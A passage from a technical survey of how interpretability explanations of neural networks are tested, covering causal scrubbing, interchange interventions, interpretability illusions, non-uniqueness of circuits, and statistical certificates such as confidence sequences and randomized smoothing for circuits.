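On its own, the 72% would also give a checker too favorable an impression. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a rule that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of 0.57, lower than the scrubbed model's 1.22. The scrubbed model still scored 72% because the shuffled baseline's loss was 4.30. The baseline was that high because the intact model is very confident, so its loss is large when its answers are scored against the wrong strings. The scrubbed model did keep some useful information, since it was right 82% of the time, compared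 with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

### Induction heads

The second case study, which *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes in full, used a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. When "Durs" appears a second time in a text, two heads in the second layer, called induction heads, attend to the "ley" that followed the first "Durs" and copy it.

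An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The information it copies from a position is called the value. In the standard account of induction, the query and the value come directly from the tokens at their positions. The key comes from a head in the first layer that passes information about each token to the next position. This lets the induction head find a position that follows an earlier copy of the current token.

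For this baseline, the researchers ran only the two induction heads on an unrelated text instead of shuffling the model's outputs. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores are shares of that 0.053 difference, so they are not comparable with the scores for parentheses.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
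| 1. Include the other first-layer heads, using attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Instead, for queries, treat three of those heads as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
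| 5. For keys, also distinguish typical from atypical tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account scored worst on queries, so the induction heads had to be using more than the current token to decide where to attend. Some of that extra information came from the preceding tokens, which help because a match on two tokens in a row is better evidence of a repeat than a match on one.

Another part of the problem was three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. In a text that mentions "Democratic" several times, one of them attends to every mention. Swapping in an attention pattern from an unrelated text makes such a head attend to the wrong words. Leaving these heads alone fixed the problem but made the hypothesis less specific. The researchers then reasoned that all copies of a token look the same to a first-layer head, so attending to an earlier copy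 should be much the same as attending to the current token. That more specific version lost only five points.

The final refinement concerned the head that passes information about the previous token. It behaves unusually around quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". A crude rule separating these cases from the rest brought the total to 89%.

These results undermine the standard account of induction in this model. They also show why the swaps have to be made together, since the account's three parts scored 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately but only 35% when combined. The refined scores call for some caution because the researchers chose their refinements using the same pairs of texts. Every experiment paired each text with the same unrelated text, which makes the versions of the account easier to compare, but an independent checker should draw new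 pairs.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should not change the answer, while a related line of work also makes swaps that should. Researchers used an early version of this related approach in 2020 to explain how transformers draw inferences involving negation, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory and treats causal scrubbing as one case of it.

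An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but sets some activation to the value it takes on a source input. The test then makes the same swap for the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the outputs agree.

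In the dice network, if the base is (5, 2, 6) and the source is (1, 4, 3), swapping node A sets A to 0, leaves B at 0, and changes the network's answer from "yes" to "no". In the algorithm, "x is above 3" becomes false, "y is above 3" stays false, and the answer also changes to "no", so the network and the algorithm agree.

This test detects an error that scrubbing misses. Suppose the hypothesis gets D backwards, so that D represents "neither x nor y is above 3" and the algorithm answers "yes" exactly when the network answers "no". The hypothesis still scores 100% under scrubbing, because two inputs that have the same value for "neither is above 3" also have the same value for "at least one is above 3". Its interchange intervention accuracy is 0%. Redwood Research acknowledges that scrubbing tests only whether a feature and an activation group the inputs the same way.

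Causal scrubbing can reject hypotheses that interchange interventions accept. It gives every route through the network its own copy of the input, so it can mix more inputs in one run than interventions on the original graph can, and some hypotheses fail only on such mixtures. This stricter test can take a lot of computation, since the number of routes may grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. It is also debatable whether failing on a mixture that no real input produces should count against an explanation of how the network handles real inputs.

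### Testing the intermediate steps

Both methods compare only final outputs in practice, so neither directly tests whether the network's intermediate activations contain what the explanation assigns to them. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require more from the producer. As well as an algorithm, the producer supplies two translators for each step: α turns the network's activations into the algorithm's features, and γ turns features back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four conditions, or axioms, each on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

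- Prefix equivalence: after the first i steps, the algorithm's features equal the features that α reads from the network.
- Component equivalence: the same holds for step i alone, when the algorithm starts from the features that α reads just before that step.
- Prefix replaceability: if the algorithm replaces the network's first i steps and γ translates the result back, the network's final output stays the same.
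- Component replaceability: the same holds when the algorithm replaces only step i.

The first condition, for example, is

Pr[ α(network's first i steps on x) = algorithm's first i steps on x ] ≥ 1 − ε

A checker can estimate ε with little compute by counting failures on a test set. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The prefix conditions are necessary because small errors add up. If each of 20 steps fails on 5% of inputs, a checker who has only the component results can't rule out that the whole explanation fails on every input.

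The main case was a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₂", and up to five variables. The model was right 99.76% of the time. In the proposed explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that are true under particular assignments of true and false to the variables, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is sufficiently active.

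Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simple description counts a neuron as active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The simple description got the pattern of active neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the decision trees. But when each description replaced the network's own computation up to that point, the simple one changed the final answer on 0.3% of formulas and the decision trees on 1.3%, so a test of outputs alone would have favored the description that was less accurate about the neurons.

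The translators need checking too. For the replacement test, γ set each active neuron to 2, although α counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, the simple description changed the answer on 13.5% of formulas, and the decision trees changed it on 25%. In a second case, a model that adds numbers modulo 113, the published explanation matched perfectly when intermediate states with the same effect on the output counted as equal. When states had to match to one decimal place, one step failed on every input. The producer therefore also has to fix the translators and the rule for equality in advance.

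Requiring simple translators can also expose an error that scrubbing and interchange interventions miss. Suppose an explanation assigns the number x to a node that holds 1/x. Each value determines the other, so both methods give the explanation a perfect score. The explanation fails the axioms if the translators must be linear, but satisfies them if α is allowed to compute 1/x.

Scrubbing has an advantage when a network stores the same information twice, because it swaps both copies in the same run. If an explanation misdescribes both copies, replacing only one may not hurt the network's performance, since the network still has the other. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions can miss such errors. They sketch a version with simultaneous replacements but have no efficient way to test it.

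### Why few researchers use it

Causal scrubbing is useful to a checker because the producer's written hypothesis determines which activations to swap. The checker can run the test without understanding how the producer found the hypothesis. The parenthesis experiments used 2,000 scrubbed runs each.

Causal scrubbing has not become standard. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey of the field, found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations. Resampling on its own is common, as in the circuit tests by Shi and colleagues, but other researchers prefer simpler replacements. OpenAI, for example, used mean ablation in its work on sparse models.

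Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, gave three reasons for this in a later review on Redwood Research's post: the method is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers put little effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful. The second reason matters most for independent checking, since people who can choose how to test their own explanations have no incentive to choose this method.

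The scores are low because the method removes every relationship in the data that the hypothesis leaves out, and trained networks use many small ones, such as the special treatment of quotation marks. An explanation short enough to read will usually omit some of them. The team also got what Shlegeris called "mediocre results" on the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small.

Shlegeris concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that such explanations were probably out of reach. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method. Shlegeris instead recommends judging techniques that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on many toy models, including the modular addition model, whose published explanation held up well.

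## How a wrong explanation can pass

Causal scrubbing gives low scores to many explanations offered in good faith. Giving a false explanation a high score is a worse error for a checker, because nothing alerts them to it. Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, acknowledges that the method can accept hypotheses that are false or incomplete in important ways. Other intervention tests can make the same error, and some of its causes are much easier to fix than others.

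### Errors that cancel out

Suppose that an explanation leaves out a component that lowers the loss by 0.2 nats on half the inputs and raises it by 0.2 nats on the rest, and that a resampling ablation removes the component's effect. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and a change of 0.2 nats multiplies or divides the probability of the correct answer by about 1.22.

| Inputs | Loss of intact network | Loss after replacement | Change |
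|---|---|---|---|
| Half where the component helps | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Half where it hurts | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The explanation gets a perfect score, although the missing component affects every input.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example with the same flaw. A network is meant to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is 1 or −1, but its answers are always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the last entry is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces it with 1 or −1 at random. The error falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Such cancellation is more likely when the network does badly at its task, because random replacements can then improve its answers more.

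The simplest remedy is to average the absolute value of the change on each input, which gives 0.20 instead of 0 in the table above. But this per-input measure also penalises explanations for leaving out harmless noise, as one commenter on the post objected. A network that stores several features in overlapping form makes small random errors, and an explanation can be right about why the network does well on average without predicting them. Averaging the signed changes is therefore enough to test a claim about why the average loss is low, but testing a claim that a component doesn't matter requires the per-input measure.

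### Hypotheses chosen to deceive

Some false hypotheses make the scrubbed network perform better than the real one. GPT-2 small, for example, has heads that work against the name-copying rule. On sentences where the rule gives the right answer, these heads only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that leaves them out improves the score. Redwood Research points out that this gain can hide the damage from leaving out something else.

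A producer who wants to deceive the checker can go further and put the correct answers into the hypothesis. Imagine a model that is asked to guess the last bit of a scrambled number but cannot unscramble it. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Declining to answer always scores 0. The model therefore guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

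The producer's false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct bit in hard rounds. Scrubbing can then replace a hard input with any input that has the same answer under the hypothesis. Half the time this is an easy input on which the model guessed that bit, so the scrubbed model gives the correct answer and earns 10 points. The scrubbed model's average score rises to about 2.6, although the model can't solve any hard rounds. A score above the model's own would look suspicious, but the producer could add other false claims that lower it.

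As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an opponent make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the scrubbed result most. Here the opponent would add that the model's answer also depends on whether the round is hard. This rules out swaps between easy and hard rounds, and the score falls back to 0.25. In the cancellation example, the opponent could require the component to keep its own activation on the inputs where it hurts performance. The average loss then rises from 0.50 to 0.60, which exposes the omission.

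Testing an explanation against an opponent's hypothesis requires a way to merge the two into one hypothesis that permits a swap only if both do. When Redwood Research published the method, nobody knew how to do this in general for hypotheses that represent the network as differently shaped graphs. Checking also takes more work with an opponent, because it depends on a search for rival hypotheses, and a pass may only mean that the search was poor. Redwood Research therefore treats explanations as arguments that later arguments can overturn, not as proofs.

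### Dormant pathways

Many claims concern a direction in a component's activation instead of the whole component. An activation made up of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a feature such as "the repeated name comes first" may correspond to the position along one line through that space. To test a direction v, a vector of length 1, researchers copy only the position along v from a source input to a base input:

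patched activation = b + ((a − b) · v) v

where a and b are the activations on the source and the base. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains v until the patch changes the output in the intended way.

This search can find a direction that the network doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a very small network, which turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected, meaning that it varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

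Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the diagonal between the first two values, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value instead gives the same output. The diagonal patch reaches it by activating the dormant second value with variation from the disconnected first value.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The Name Mover Heads rely on a signal about whether the repeated name comes first or second, and Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to it. The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

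| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, replacing the activation only along the learned direction had a large effect, although replacing the entire activation had almost none. Removing the part of the direction that the following weights ignore eliminated most of that effect. Removing the ignored part made little difference in the residual stream, where the signal does travel. This illusion can easily arise in MLPs because the following weights ignore at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions.

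Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that real inputs vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction will usually have an ignored part. They also noted that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure logits because several components often share a signal, so a component can matter even if it can't change the answer alone.

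Wu and colleagues then applied the removal test to the third value in the small network, which does carry the signal, and found that it kept only 20% of its effect. The figure is this low because removing the ignored part shortens the vector, and they patched with the shortened version. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as the formula above requires, restores 100% of the effect. But the misleading diagonal also keeps 100% after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction and both vectors reduce to it. So although the small network shows how the illusion arises, it isn't evidence that the removal test detects it.

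The two sides seem to disagree more about terminology than about the facts. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend the simpler check of patching the whole activation at the same place and comparing the effects. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part's effect can therefore exceed the whole's only if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, the third value and the misleading diagonal each change the output by 4, the opposite diagonal changes it by −4, and the whole hidden layer changes it by 4. The check would miss the misleading diagonal because its effect only equals that of the whole layer. The check works in GPT-2 small, where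 the part's effect of 46.7% is far above the whole activation's −8%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to how DAS chooses directions, because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Across fourteen language models, patching the resulting directions just before the output had a larger effect than patching the whole activation on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the directions to match the effect of the whole-activation patch. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful exceeds the effect of the whole-activation patch by 17 percentage points.

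### Right on the test data, wrong elsewhere

Researchers often simplify a network before explaining it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether these simplified versions still match the original network on new kinds of input.

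Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, to predict which type of bracket closes next. They then reduced the queries and keys in the second layer to four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

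Another simplification, in which each position put all its attention on the single best match, erred in the opposite direction. It reproduced the original model well except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. The original got about 75% of those right and the simplified model did slightly better, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have overestimated the original. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the original and simplified versions of models trained to complete Java code when they tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

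A feature that accounts for little of the variation in a network's activations can still affect its answers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When its activations were limited to the two main directions of variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept.

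If the producer has declared a domain, an explanation that fails outside it isn't false. But a checker may still use it there, for example to predict how a model will behave in untested situations. To test whether the explanation holds for that use, the checker needs inputs that differ from the producer's data in the relevant way, such as deeper nesting, because new samples from the same distribution would not reveal the problem.

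### Many explanations with perfect scores

An explanation can score perfectly without being the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

One search found 85 circuits in a neural network that could each compute XOR with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, or about 45,500 in total, where a valid interpretation treats every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that matches its activations. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to find places in the network that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

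The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 circuits passed.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since some circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection. A minimality test like that of Shi and colleagues would remove such duplicates. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different algorithm because it uses one more neuron. They suggest requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out, or combining several criteria.

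The problem also arises in published research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two papers on the same algorithmic task that proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though both mechanisms seemed valid.

If several explanations correctly predict the effect of an intervention, a checker who only needs that prediction can use any of them. But a regulator who wants to know which of two procedures a model uses can't find out from a test that both explanations pass.

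### Maps that fit anything

DAS matches an algorithm's variables to a network's activations with a linear map, specifically a rotation of the activation space. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and some features appear to be encoded nonlinearly, so researchers may want to allow more flexible maps.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map between them. The proof needs some fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different hidden activations. Such activations still contain the whole input, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input and carry out the algorithm itself, although the explanation attributes that computation to the network. After a swap, the map can also pick hidden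 activations that make the network give the required output.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues fitted nonlinear maps to untrained language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name-copying task. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task. But the map needed for a perfect match became less complex as training progressed.

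Allowing only linear maps prevents this result, but it would also reject a correct explanation of a feature that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Linear maps can also support wrong explanations, as the misleading directions in GPT-2 small show. A checker can still fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights. If the explanation fits that copy equally well, the match is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

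### When a stricter test is not enough

Scoring each input separately exposes cancellation, patching whole activations exposes many dormant pathways, and testing on new kinds of input exposes explanations that hold only on the original test data. Combining methods also helps, because each of the three in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

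Testing more swaps won't expose a wrong explanation if the map is unrestricted, because such a map can match the algorithm on every swap. The checker therefore has to limit which maps are allowed before the producer starts fitting one. When several explanations pass, stricter tests can eliminate some of them, but choosing among those that pass every test requires a rule for judging which is better.

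Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus the explanation's complexity. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves this score. If the complexity includes the map, a map that carries out the whole algorithm incurs a large penalty. Producer and checker would still have to agree on how to measure complexity, because different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

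## Statistical certificates for circuits and interventions

Even when a producer and a checker agree on a test, the result depends on which inputs they draw. If an automatic method found the circuit, the circuit also depends on the inputs used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when those inputs change.

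They used EAP-IG, a popular method that estimates each edge's effect on every example, averages the estimates and keeps the edges with the largest averages. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. A value of 1 means the circuits are identical.

| | Resampled examples | New examples | Paraphrased prompts |
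|---|---|---|---|
| Average over models and tasks | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Two circuits of 100 edges each with an index of 0.56 share about 72 edges. Resampling reduced the overlap most, perhaps because it draws examples with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them each time. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task with reported figures reached it.

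The figure for paraphrased prompts may be too favorable, because it leaves out the task of choosing a singular or plural verb. On that task, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges. A better way of scoring edges made circuits more stable under resampling but did not remove the differences between templates.

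Circuits extracted from the same network can differ even if the network uses a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed, but in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the model's circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

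A checker might therefore want to know how well a circuit performs on average over the whole declared domain, and whether slightly different examples would have led to the same circuit. Two methods published in 2026 each address one of these questions.

### A score as an average over inputs and interventions

Amir Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* starts from a finished explanation. The producer declares a distribution of inputs, D, and a distribution of interventions, Π. Each test draws one of each and gives a score Y between 0 and 1. The claim is about the average score over everything that could have been drawn:

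θ = E[ Y(x, i) ], with x drawn from D and i from Π

In an interchange intervention, for example, Y is 1 if the network and the explanation give the same output and 0 otherwise. Π determines which activations the test swaps and which inputs the replacements come from.

If the checker fixes the number of tests n in advance, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed for a margin of ±ε with confidence 1 − δ:

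n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, the required number of runs is ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,450. A margin of five points requires only 738. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how long the producer took to find the explanation, although each run takes more compute in a larger network.

### Stopping early

People rarely wait for the last run before looking at the results. A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the sample size is fixed in advance, but each additional look adds another chance to miss it. For normally distributed data, the chance that at least one ordinary interval misses is about 19% after ten evenly spaced looks, and it approaches 100% as the looks continue. A producer who stops at the first favorable result can therefore certify a false claim.

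A confidence sequence fixes this. It gives an interval for every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. One simple construction divides the allowed error among the sample sizes:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), with margin √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n )

The δₙ add up to δ, so the checker can look at the results after every run and stop at any time. But the intervals are wider, so a margin of one point now takes about 139,000 runs.

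Betting sequences need far fewer samples when the scores vary little. The test of whether the true average could be m uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether each score will be above or below m. Each score Y multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ is the bet, chosen before Y is known. If m is the true average, the game is fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method therefore rules out every m for which the gambler reaches $20.

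Suppose the explanation agrees with the network on every test and the checker wants to rule out a true average of 90%. With bets capped at 0.5, each run multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 runs are enough. When Asiaee compared a network with an unchanged copy of itself, certifying at least 90% agreement took 64 runs with betting and 889 with the Hoeffding sequence. In most of the other experiments, betting reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30. When the checker looked at the results after every ten runs, the 95% intervals from betting still contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 trials.

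Testing many components requires a further correction, such as the Bonferroni correction that Shi and colleagues applied to edges. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* instead limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass, and allows testing to stop at any time.

### Searching for failures

A checker may concentrate on interventions where the explanation seems likely to fail. A plain average of the results would then make the explanation look worse than it is over Π. Importance weights correct for this by multiplying each score by Π(i)/q(i), where q(i) is the probability that the checker picks intervention i. If the checker picks an intervention four times as often as sampling from Π would, its score counts a quarter as much. To keep any single score from counting too much, Asiaee drew 70% of the interventions from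 Π itself, which limits the weights to 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

The search took more runs at the median when it learned from earlier failures than when it sampled at random from Π. Showing that a poor explanation scored below 70% took a median of 118 runs with learning and 88 with random sampling. Certifying a good explanation at 90% took 3,800 and 1,217. Each median comes from only five trials, so the difference between 118 and 88 may be chance.

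The poor explanation failed on almost half of all tests, so random sampling found failures easily. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about rare failures, which are the main reason to search.

### The same explanation at two swap rates

Asiaee first tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set. The explanations were simplified versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. With probability p, each test swapped a remaining unit's activation for its value on another image, deciding separately for each unit. It made the same swaps in the original network and compared the digits the two networks predicted.

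| Simplified version, with 256 units | Agreement at p = 0.1 | Runs to certify 90% (betting / Hoeffding) | Agreement at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 64 / 1,141 | 68.9% |
| Merge units using fitted linear formulas | 98.4% | 93 / 1,219 | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 249 / 3,549 | 52.1% |

All three versions pass at 90% if the test swaps a tenth of the units, but none comes close to passing if it swaps half. There is no statistical basis for choosing the right fraction, so the checker should set it in advance or ask for results at several fractions.

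The second experiment used the name-copying task in GPT-2 small. It ran the model on a corrupted sentence, replaced some heads' activations with those from the intact sentence, and measured how much of the original logit difference this restored. A 13-head version of the IOI circuit restored 97.2% on average. The betting method certified restoration of at least 90% after 102 runs and at least 95% after 357. The Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875 runs to certify 90% and could not certify 95% within 2,000.

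Three Name Mover Heads alone restored 96.4%, and certifying that they restore at least 90% took 110 runs. On the intact sentence, these heads' activations already carry the correct name, so copying them restores the answer without testing how the model found it. The result for 13 heads is therefore weak evidence about the other ten. The checker would also need to know how well random heads do on the same test.

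The score also counts anything above 100% as 100%, which hides cases where the heads favor the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Because the score is an average, it can also hide rare failures. Ruling those out would require a guarantee for every input in a region, which neural network verifiers can sometimes provide.

### When more runs don't help

Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a score and can't determine whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. A small example adapted from *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why more data may not help.

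Suppose head A feeds head B, and B normally outputs the same number as A. Call their outputs a and b, both 0 on the original input. The network's output could be explained as a + b or as a + b + a(b − a).

- If a researcher sets A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both explanations predict 2.
- If the researcher sets only B to 1, both predict 1.
- If the researcher sets A to 1 and holds B at 0, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

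Replacing one head at a time cannot distinguish the two explanations, even with a million runs. The problem is usually less absolute in real models. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 pairs of attention layers and runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, and replacing one output at a time always had some sensitivity to the interactions they considered. But in 171 cases, the mean squared effect of an interaction like the one above was more than ten times as large when they replaced both outputs.

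Kadu and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit directly. Changing one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name altered a Name Mover Head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its usual size. Effects measured one head at a time therefore seem to carry over in this circuit, although they call this result exploratory.

### Letting subsamples vote on a circuit

The second method certifies that a circuit is stable. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) adapted randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier's answers robust to small changes in its input. It runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input hardly changes which copies are likely, so it can't overturn a large majority.

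Here the "input" is the dataset used to find the circuit, and each possible component gets its own vote:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p_del.
2. Run the circuit-finding method on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Put a component in the circuit if its true probability of appearing is above a threshold τ, with high confidence. Certify it as out if its probability of being absent is above τ.
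5. Abstain on all other components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p_del) ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, the formula gives 5.67, so r = 5.

To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability p_delʳ, step 1 deletes all of them and the replacement has no effect. The replacement can therefore change a component's probability of appearing by at most 1 − p_delʳ. A component whose probability started above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − p_delʳ) is at least ½, and solving for r gives the formula.

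This argument shows that a component keeps its majority, but not that it stays above the 95% threshold. After five edits, a component that started just above 95% could fall to about 54%. It would still have a simple majority, but the method would abstain and leave it out. The paper's theorem, that the certified decision itself stays the same, is therefore stronger than what the proof establishes. A checker who repeats the procedure on an edited dataset could get a different circuit without contradicting the proof.

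### Smaller circuits that outperform the model

Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with those the underlying method finds in a single run. The vision results are for ResNet-101, an image classifier, and the language results are for GPT-2 small. Each figure is for the circuit size with the highest accuracy.

| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Components kept (ordinary / certified) | Edits covered |
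|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% / 34% | 1 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% / 27% | 1 |
| Photos chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% / 34% | 1 |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% / 13% | 9 |
| Harder IOI prompts with distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% / 30% | 42 |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% / 1% | 50 |

Certified circuits were usually much smaller and at least as accurate. Some of the gain comes from averaging over many subsamples, but on images the certified circuits clearly outperformed a majority vote over the same subsamples. This suggests that dropping components that appear only some of the time helps.

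The accuracy figures for images don't show that the circuits are faithful to the model. Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class only on pictures of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. On photos chosen to fool classifiers, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, whereas a faithful circuit would have reproduced most of the model's mistakes.

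In the language results, the guarantees covering 42 or 50 edits required deleting 99% of the examples. With datasets of 100 prompts, that leaves one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs. An edge can't appear in more than 85% of runs unless it also appears in some of the empty ones, so these guarantees depend on what the software does with an empty dataset.

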